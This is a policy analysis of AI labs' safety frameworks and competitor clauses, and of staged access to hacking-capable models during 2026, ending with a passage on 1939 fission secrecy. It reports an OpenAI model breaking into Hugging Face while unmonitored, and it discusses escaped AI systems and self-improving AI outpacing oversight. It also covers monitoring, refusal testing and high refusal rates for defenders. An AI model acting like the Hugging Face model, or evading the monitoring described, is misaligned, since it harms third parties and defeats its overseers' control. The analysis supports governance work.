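Most of the companies in these cases decided how to respond only after a rival had acted. Since 2023, many large developers have published safety frameworks that state in advance which dangerous capabilities would require them to add safeguards. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with a framework by October 2025. At least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) indicated that they might take other developers' models into account.

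OpenAI and Anthropic allowed themselves to lower their safeguards after a dangerous model had triggered them. Meta instead defined danger so that a rival's model may keep the safeguards from being triggered at all.

### From threshold to safeguard

For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Each area has two capability thresholds, "High" for models that make existing dangers significantly worse and "Critical" for models that create a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human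 help.

OpenAI's staff test each new frontier model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of the company's leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. A second report describes the safeguards and the case for relying on them, which might be that the model refuses harmful requests even when users try to trick it, that monitors will catch misusers before they do much damage, or that only trustworthy people will get access. The group judges whether the safeguards are enough and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI may bring in outside testers, but it doesn't need any outsider's agreement.

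OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys a model rated High. For one rated Critical, it must also have them during development, and it committed to halting development until it had worked out what safeguards would be sufficient.

A rival's release could first affect this process by changing whether a model meets the threshold. OpenAI mostly prevented that by using fixed baselines. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021, so an OpenAI model that could do this would still be High after a rival released one with the same ability. The cybersecurity threshold is less clear. A model can reach High by removing "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, but OpenAI gave no date for "existing", so someone could argue that a rival's model had already removed them.

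### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI published its first framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), in December of that year. According to Williams and colleagues, it had no competitor clause. OpenAI added one in April 2025, for cases in which another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires of itself if it

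- rigorously confirms that this has happened,
- judges that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

The change can apply only to the capability in question, so a rival's hacking model is no excuse for weaker safeguards in biology.

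OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), refers to a rival that "releases" a high-risk system. The framework uses the words "develop or release", so a model that a rival has built but kept private could count as well. But the public can't misuse a private model unless someone steals or leaks it. OpenAI would therefore find it hard to argue that lowering its own safeguards in response to a private model added no meaningful risk of misuse.

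The weaker a rival's safeguards are, the less the promise to stay more protective than the rival requires. In an invented example, a rival's model helps everyone who tries to misuse it. A hundred people try to misuse OpenAI's model, and its safeguards stop 90 of them. Half of those 90 give up, and the other half switch to the rival's model and succeed, so 55 people succeed in total. OpenAI then weakens its safeguards so that they stop only 10 people, 5 of whom switch. Now 95 people succeed, although OpenAI's model is still more protective than the rival's.

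So the condition about overall risk has to provide most of the protection. In the example, OpenAI could meet that condition only by wrongly assuming that nearly everyone it stopped would switch to the rival. Outsiders would find the condition hard to check, because in the clause OpenAI promised supporting information only for the claim that its safeguards were better than the rival's. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, though it may redact or summarise it.

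OpenAI can also take rivals into account less conspicuously. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", looking at rivals' models that have crossed the same threshold and any public evidence of their safeguards. None of the four conditions applies to this step. The group could decide that fairly modest safeguards were sufficient because a rival's model already posed most of the risk. OpenAI could then say that it had met its usual standard rather than lowered it, and so had nothing to acknowledge. It may not have intended this, but it didn't explain how much weight the group should give to rivals or how this step relates to the clause.

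### Anthropic's move from emergencies to small increments

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a situation in which AI could help stop a clearly bad actor who was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with government authorities.

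In October 2024 Anthropic added a much broader clause, which was still in version 2.2 of May 2025. It said Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's stated reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

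This changed the purpose of the exception. In 2023, Anthropic would have loosened its restrictions to help avert a catastrophe. From 2024, it could lower its safeguards even if doing so made no one safer, as long as it didn't add much to a danger someone else had created. It also no longer had to consult a government first, though it promised to lobby one.

The clauses that the two companies had in 2025 look alike, but their conditions differ:

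| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival has done | Developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Passed a threshold, or come close, without equivalent safeguards, and so put the world at serious risk |
| How much risk the change may add | No meaningful increase, in OpenAI's judgement | Anthropic takes it for granted that the increase is small |
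| Lowest permitted level of safeguards | Above the rival's | No limit in the clause |
| What the company must acknowledge | That it is making the change | The overall risk from AI systems, including its own |
| What else it must do | Share information showing that it is still more protective than the rival | Invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate |

OpenAI's conditions are stricter about its own conduct, because it must test the claim that the added risk is small, while Anthropic assumed it. But Anthropic's clause addresses a problem that OpenAI's conditions don't, which is that small increases in risk can add up across the industry. A single company can't prevent this, but a government could. The clause's weakness is that Anthropic could lower its safeguards immediately, while regulation might take years or never come.

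In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0, so the table shows its position before then.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, contained no comparison with competitors. In the second version, from February 2025, the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but still argues that certain safeguards have much less social value if only some developers use them.

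The September version also says that Google DeepMind may adjust its recommended security levels, which are meant to prevent theft of a model's weights. One possible reason is that the model's capabilities don't differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker security. Another is that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. This second reason doesn't depend on rivals, so the company could lower its security even if no rival had released anything comparable.

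This is narrower than OpenAI's clause because it covers theft, not misuse of a hosted model by its users. But it is also looser, since the passages Williams and colleagues quote contain no promise to announce the change or to stay ahead of the rival.

### When the rival's model changes the threshold

Meta's first Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic threat scenario. A model reaches the critical threshold only if the scenario wouldn't happen without that particular model.

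This makes the order of releases very important. Suppose Meta and a rival build equally capable models, and either would enable a terrorist to make a weapon that nobody could make otherwise. If Meta's is the only such model, it is critical. If the rival has already released its model, the terrorist could use that one, so on a literal reading Meta's is no longer critical, although it is just as dangerous. On the same reading, if both models are available, neither is critical, because a terrorist without one could use the other. Williams and colleagues call this comparison a core part of Meta's approach, but they find it unclear how Meta applies it.

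They also point out that Meta's policy could lead developers that compare themselves with Meta to lower their own safeguards. When Meta decides how to release a model below its critical threshold, it weighs the benefits as well as the risks, which may make it more willing to release the model with weaker safeguards.

Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, calls for a broad assessment of whether a model has reached a threshold. The assessment covers how much the model adds to the tools and information people already have, including open-weight models. Each new open-weight model raises the baseline for this comparison, but the comparison is only one of several considerations, so a rival's release needn't decide the result.

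Amazon's framework, published in the same month, sets thresholds for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They depend on whether a model gives people material help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Williams and colleagues think "existing tools" might include AI models, in which case the thresholds rise whenever someone releases a better one. If the phrase covers only tools like search engines, a competitor's release changes very little.

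Elon Musk's xAI also had a framework by October 2025, but Williams and colleagues didn't include it among the six that refer to competitors. They say "at least" six do, so xAI's framework may refer to them too.

Outsiders can more easily notice when a developer uses a competitor clause than when it counts rivals' models in setting its threshold. To use its clause, OpenAI would have to admit that it had a dangerous model and was protecting it less than it had planned to. A company that counts rivals' models can just report that its own model didn't reach the threshold. Readers would need to know which other models the company had compared it with to tell whether the model was harmless or was dangerous but came after similar models from rivals.

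### The companies' reasons

OpenAI argued that another developer's poorly protected model could significantly raise the baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. Anthropic cited the small increase in risk, and Google DeepMind argued that some safeguards work only if everyone adopts them. Williams and colleagues find the basic idea intuitively reasonable.

They suspect that companies also worry about falling behind competitors, though none of the frameworks gives this as a reason. Safeguards can be expensive and delay releases. But Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff, and protect a company's image after an accident. So a company that keeps its safeguards when a rival has none may not lose as much as it fears.

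Google DeepMind's argument is convincing for some kinds of theft. A foreign intelligence agency that wants a particular capability can steal it from whichever developer has the weakest security. If five companies have equally capable models and one protects its weights poorly, the other four may spend a great deal on security without keeping the capability from that agency. Their security would still protect their own trade secrets and stop thieves who could not get into the fifth company.

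The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because the danger comes from the AI system itself and not from a person choosing between two models. A second poorly controlled system adds its own danger, and Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped systems might make each other more dangerous, for instance by sharing code and strategies.

OpenAI's clause about rivals' releases covers all three areas of its framework, including AI that improves AI. OpenAI warns that a model at the Critical level in that area could develop faster than people can oversee it. A rival's uncontrolled system would add to the danger from OpenAI's rather than replace it. OpenAI could reply that the clause's condition about overall risk would then forbid it to lower its safeguards. If so, the clause should have little use in this area, and OpenAI would lose little by excluding it.

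### What GovAI objects to

Williams and colleagues, in their brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), think measuring marginal risk is generally sensible. They object only to using competitors as the baseline, partly because a developer can easily misjudge a rival's capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI's own experience in 2026 illustrates how demanding the "rigorously confirm" requirement is. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports from the account of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the company's monitoring wasn't running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what that model could do. A company could make the same mistake about a competitor's model, which it knows far less well than its own.

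But even if companies measured everything perfectly, Williams and colleagues would still object that the least responsible developer could set the industry's baseline and that risk could creep up unnoticed. They add that a company that lowered its safeguards might lose public trust and might find it harder to defend itself in court, because it had already recognised the danger.

If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards after a rival's release, it must keep them stronger than the rival's and announce the change. This prevents OpenAI from undercutting the rival and lets critics respond, but it doesn't stop risk from increasing gradually. OpenAI could limit the total increase in risk since a fixed date, much as it already uses 2021 as a baseline for its biology threshold.

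The objection applies more strongly to Meta's definition, under which a model stops being critical as soon as another would do the same job. OpenAI must at least consider how much risk its change would add. A model that made an attack much cheaper or easier, but not newly possible, might also fall below Meta's threshold.

Williams and colleagues conclude that nobody should accept these comparisons as best practice without more analysis and public discussion, but they don't call for a ban. They note that the EU's Code of Practice seems to permit the comparisons for security when the other model is open, but is less clear about safety.

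### Have developers used these clauses?

If OpenAI or Anthropic had used its 2025 clause, there should be a public statement, since both promised some form of public acknowledgment. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues described no such use and discussed the clauses' effects only as possibilities.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave other reasons for the two releases described earlier that might look like examples. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that even maliciously fine-tuned versions of the model were below High, so it had no High safeguards to lower. Anthropic said that new safeguards had allowed it to release Claude Fable 5. These two cases can't show that no developer has ever used such a clause, and a company that takes rivals into account at the threshold might never have to say so.

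During 2026 OpenAI mostly moved towards stricter safeguards. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, it began to suspect that another of its models, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 18 August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would need roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

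OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the *Preparedness Framework*, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting it. OpenAI's post didn't mention the competitor clause, so it is unclear whether OpenAI will keep it.

The old version still applied two weeks later. On 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* and linked to its announcement of the April 2025 framework. In that framework, OpenAI had said it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical. The competitor clause in force therefore dated from a time when, by OpenAI's own account, it had no Critical model. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards for Critical models too, but doesn't explain how this fits with the promise to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

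OpenAI has a second set of rules that could limit its use of the clause. On 28 May 2026, it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, while describing the *Preparedness Framework* as still "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The newer document commits OpenAI not to deploy a model that poses an unacceptable risk unless further safeguards sufficiently reduce that risk. This rule has no exception for rivals. The document also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards under the competitor clause, it would still have to satisfy the newer document's rule on unacceptable risk.

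OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company was requiring stronger evidence throughout training that its models behaved as intended. It was also holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because meeting its safety standards required more time.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Pausing despite that uncertainty is how the clause should work, since OpenAI may lower its safeguards only after confirming that a rival's are weaker.

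But the pause is a poor test of whether OpenAI would resist using the clause. OpenAI's own models had caused the trouble, and another company's weaker safeguards would not have excused letting those models attack someone else. A better test would be a case in which customers were leaving for a rival's less restricted model and the main danger was misuse by the public.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed common standards for the industry, so that careful companies wouldn't be at a disadvantage. Every company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed an agreed level of capability. Altman and Brockman did not specify how anyone would enforce this.

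They would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. According to InfoCom, which cites TechCrunch, Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code. Common standards would remove much of the reason for a competitor clause, but companies would still need a reliable way to compare their models.

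## What happened to restricted access for AI models that can hack?

Hacking is the dangerous capability where outsiders can best see how access changed as rivals caught up. During 2026, AISI tested competing models on the same simulated attack while their developers were still deciding who could use them.

### Who got Mythos Preview

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it was giving Claude Mythos Preview to the first members of Project Glasswing. They were eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for finding flaws in the members' software and in open-source software. It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

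Anthropic restricted the model because it could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers had fixed both by the time of the announcement.

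Anthropic also expected other developers to have similar capabilities soon, including some who might not deploy them safely. This was part of the case for restraint from the start, because defenders had to finish their repairs before then. In April Anthropic said only that other developers would not take long to catch up. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

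By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had been in general use for almost six weeks. Whether it had already ended Anthropic's lead depends on which version of Mythos Preview is used for comparison.

### How close GPT-5.5 came

AISI's simulated attack, called The Last Ones, takes place on a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this. Each model got ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

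Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, in 3 of its 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 later also finished in 3 of 10 attempts, but by then Anthropic had given AISI a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 times. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports both results, and adds that the newer version was the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial systems. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

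With only ten attempts each, two equally good models could easily end up three successes apart. But Epoch AI's broader comparison, which combined several hacking benchmarks, also favours Mythos Preview. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 only two to three months ahead. Epoch AI also explains that Mythos Preview had two versions, an early internal one and a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to Glasswing's members. People who concluded that GPT-5.5 had caught up may have been comparing it with the weaker version.

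The models faced no penalty for setting off alarms in the undefended network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### How close open-weight models came

In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, based on two leading Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI describes it as time for defenders who have the best closed models to prepare before others get similar capabilities without the safeguards.

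The estimate combines results from short tasks and from long attacks on simulated networks. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a single program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best hacking models at release, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on long attacks. AISI considers the evidence from long attacks weaker because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

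Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two defenders, the companies Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating security incidents and discovering flaws. This needn't contradict AISI, because a model can be good at finding flaws and still get stuck halfway through a long attack. GLM-5.2 could therefore replace a closed model for some jobs months before it could for others.

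Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer on the long attack. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it before Moonshot was due to publish the weights in late July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

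Kimi K3 did much worse at writing exploits for known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. It never achieved the most serious result, making the target run code of the attacker's choosing, in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. That would make sense if Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on answers from hosted models whose safeguards blocked requests for exploits, but this is only a hypothesis.

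*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) is the newest comparison and the source of Epoch AI's figure for GLM-5.3. It is hard to give a single length for Anthropic's lead because the tests differ. OpenAI offered the public a fairly similar hosted model about two weeks after Mythos Preview appeared. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 just over three months after Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 could occasionally finish the same simulated attack, but it was still far behind at exploits.

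By late July, four publicly available closed models had also finished The Last Ones, according to UK AISI and CAISI. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have got the same results. Once several companies had models this capable, the practical question was who could use them with fewer safeguards.

### How OpenAI widened access

OpenAI started a vetted-access programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Members had to prove who they were, and OpenAI still prohibited them from creating malware, stealing data or testing systems without authorisation. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) and *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describe two later expansions, and Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*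 (2026) and *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describe two more.

| Date | What changed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April | OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests | To prepare for more capable OpenAI models in the following months |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber became available in a limited preview | To spread AI-powered defence more widely |
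| June | Approved security companies could build GPT-5.5 with vetted access into their products | To help them protect their customers |
| August | Vetted defenders could use GPT-5.6-Cyber | To prepare companies for attacks that AI carries out by itself |

None of these reasons was a comparable release by Anthropic or an open-weight developer. The reason given in August was a growing threat, which could include rivals' models, but OpenAI had also just found that its own forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

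Expert Insights' *OpenAI Fires Back at Anthropic With A New Agent* presents OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber as an answer to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced a week earlier. Mythos Preview may have influenced when OpenAI made its announcement, but OpenAI already had its vetting programme and probably needed more than a week to adapt and test a model.

The two companies also chose their users differently. Anthropic selected organisations. OpenAI wanted to replace case-by-case decisions with automated identity checks, so that defensive tools would be "as widely available as possible while preventing misuse", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

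### How Anthropic widened access

The clearest case of a company citing rivals is Anthropic's expansion of Project Glasswing on 2 June, which added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic explained the expansion partly by predicting that others would have Mythos-class models within a year. But it was responding to models it expected rather than one already on sale, and it only gave more defenders access. New members still had to meet its security requirements, and the public still couldn't use the model.

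In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it needed highly robust safeguards before it could release such a model generally, and that no developer it knew of had them yet. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, citing new safeguards. The two are consistent if Anthropic had meant that it was hard to make safeguards both strong and precise enough to tell attack from defence, as it may have. Fable 5's safeguards were less ambitious, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes them as blocking cybersecurity tasks. Blocking these tasks protects the public but also turns away many honest users, which is why Anthropic kept Mythos 5 for selected defenders.

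Three days after that release, the US government ordered Anthropic under export control rules to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order had nothing to do with competitors' products. According to the security news site Red Hot Cyber, even Glasswing's members lost both models. Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations.

In August, Anthropic announced that it would offer Mythos to more defenders through its Cyber Verification Program, which had until then given vetted organisations Opus and Sonnet models with fewer safeguards. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says the safeguards were reduced to limit interruptions to legitimate security work. On 6 October, Anthropic opened three levels of access, and security teams could apply for a level based on the work they did. Glasswing's members moved to the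 level called Specialized Access.

This brought Anthropic closer to OpenAI's system of applications and levels. Anthropic may not have copied OpenAI, because it promised a verification programme on 7 April, a week before OpenAI's first expansion. But OpenAI's original programme predated that promise and could have influenced it.

Anthropic kept pairing a public Fable with a restricted Mythos in later versions, but the restricted model wasn't always its best at hacking. Anthropic reported that its general-purpose Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% without safeguards on the hacking benchmark CyScenarioBench, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also cut Mythos prices. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the credits ran out, while Mythos 5.2 started at $8 and $40.

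### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI explained in August that its concern about GPT-6 Astra came from its own tests. It declared the model Critical on 1 September and began offering it to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. OpenAI said paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would get access over the following days.

OpenAI said stronger safeguards made this possible and did not mention a competitor's release as a reason. Its staff tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, and OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. Because Astra still failed to refuse some of the test requests, OpenAI also relies on monitoring.

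Outside tests indicate how much harm the safeguards have to prevent. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that people could use the model to do meaningful damage to real systems, though the model had not succeeded against fully hardened targets.

On 1 December AISI reported results on a harder simulation, Zero Energy. AISI had spent five months building this network with stronger protections and had not deliberately left attackers a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to break in. A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

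Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. It also lists reasons for caution: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network, one important Windows protection was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the test didn't prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or that it could evade a capable security team.

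Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* concludes from the results that both Astra models are far more capable than Mythos Preview. They probably are, since Mythos Preview often failed on a much easier network. But AISI has published no Zero Energy results for any Anthropic model, so the test can't show which developer is ahead now.

In November, between Astra's release and these results, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI again chose who could use it first, even though Mythos-class models and Kimi K3 were already available in some form. Anthropic's benchmark table lists GPT-6 Cyber at 61% on CyScenarioBench and Mythos 5.2 at 76.3%, but the two scores come from different tasks, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic's model is better.

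### What defenders did with the head start

By early June, Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's announcement did not include how many they had fixed, but it said the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying them, telling the people responsible and patching them. In Commey's model, defenders win the race only when they have put protection in place, so finding flaws is not enough.

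The clearest figure for repairs comes from a model that was never restricted. According to the security news site CyberScoop, defenders used Claude Security, then based on the publicly available Opus 4.8, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These may have been easier or less serious than the flaws Mythos Preview found. But the figure shows that defenders could do a good deal without privileged access, and that help with patching mattered, as did a better model for finding flaws.

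Nobody has published a comparison of what the same members would have found with GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, so nobody can say how many of the 10,000 discoveries required Mythos Preview. It is also unknown how many of those flaws attackers would have found first. A few months were clearly enough to fix some old and serious flaws, such as those in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, but not enough for the industry as a whole. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three security organisations concluded that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who used AI to find flaws faster than anyone could patch them.

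The head start also covered only the capabilities that models had in April. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, they would reach the level of GPT-6 Astra in March or April 2027. This is a rough extrapolation, because open models may take longer to match sudden jumps by closed ones. Defenders who had patched every vulnerability Mythos Preview could find would still have to prepare for a model that broke into a network with no planted weaknesses.

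### Who was left out

About 200 organisations had joined Project Glasswing by June. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so the project had reached at most one in a thousand of them. The first group included few power, water or healthcare organisations, and Anthropic tried to include more in the second.

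The programme was broader than its numbers alone suggest, because everyone who installs an update benefits when the Linux Foundation or Microsoft fixes a flaw. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing such organisations first is a sensible use of scarce access, but it does much less for a hospital with old or custom-made software, because no large vendor will fix that software.

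Critics also objected to developers deciding who got access. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* asks who benefits when a handful of companies that already dominate the industry get the best models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that access to models has become a competitive advantage in cybersecurity, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. A security company that OpenAI or Anthropic turns down may have to compete with one they accepted. OpenAI's partner programme extends the benefit to the customers of approved security companies, but it also makes OpenAI's approval more valuable.

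In August, Axios reported that many defenders without special access were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, much as Hugging Face's team had in July.

Others suspected that the restriction was marketing, since a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell gets a lot of attention. Big Technology suggested that the story of Mythos might be grander than reality. Willison (2026) took the opposite view on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. AISI's tests and Epoch AI's index mostly support him, since both found a real jump in ability, but they can't rule out that Anthropic also welcomed the publicity. The charge of exaggeration is stronger against the idea that only Anthropic had such a model, because that stopped being true within weeks.

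## Does one publication free other scientists to publish?

Anthropic widened access to Mythos Preview in stages and could have withdrawn it at any point, but a scientist who publishes a finding can't take it back. Others who have made the same discovery, or the next one, must then decide whether there is still any point in keeping quiet. Nuclear physicists, biologists and software security researchers have argued about this openly. The physicists stopped withholding their results after one team published, and began withholding them again about a year later.

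### How physicists lost a secret in 1939

In January 1939, physicists in New York learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If the split released more neutrons, these could split further nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had feared such a bomb for years. In 1935 he had proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart (1976) recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that the leading British physicists were unenthusiastic because they disliked secrecy and thought his chain reaction unworkable.

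On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was also working on fission. He said that physicists in New York might decide to withhold results, and that he would send a cable if they did. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot but didn't mention secrecy. No cable had come by mid-March, when Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

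Fermi, Szilard and others at Columbia had independently found the same thing. They had already sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, but Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded a reluctant Fermi to ask the journal to delay them. When news of the French paper arrived, Fermi said there was no longer any secret to keep.

Szilard disagreed. Nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, which would show whether a chain reaction could sustain itself. He also thought American silence would put pressure on Joliot, because the Americans could read his results and he couldn't read theirs. Szilard expected restraint to give the Americans an advantage, whereas companies usually fear it will put them at a disadvantage.

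George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, had to decide. Meanwhile, Szilard's friends were recruiting others. On 31 March they cabled Halban to propose that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who made each discovery first, but delay printing. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and Niels Bohr agreed to support the plan, though Bohr doubted it would work. A team in Washington also promised to cooperate.

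The French replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because an American news agency had already reported the Washington team's work. This was a mistake, since the two teams' findings only sounded alike in the news report. The Washington team had seen only the few neutrons that uranium gives off some seconds after fission, which aren't enough to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained the difference, but Joliot still chose to publish.

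The French had other reasons too. They believed in open science, feared that rivals would publish first, and needed money to develop nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a plan that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing at Columbia. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history of the bomb project, Smyth attributes Joliot's refusal to a letter that an American team had sent to the *Physical Review* before everyone had joined the agreement. Weart's account is probably the better guide to what the French thought, since he used Joliot's papers and Kowarski's recollections.

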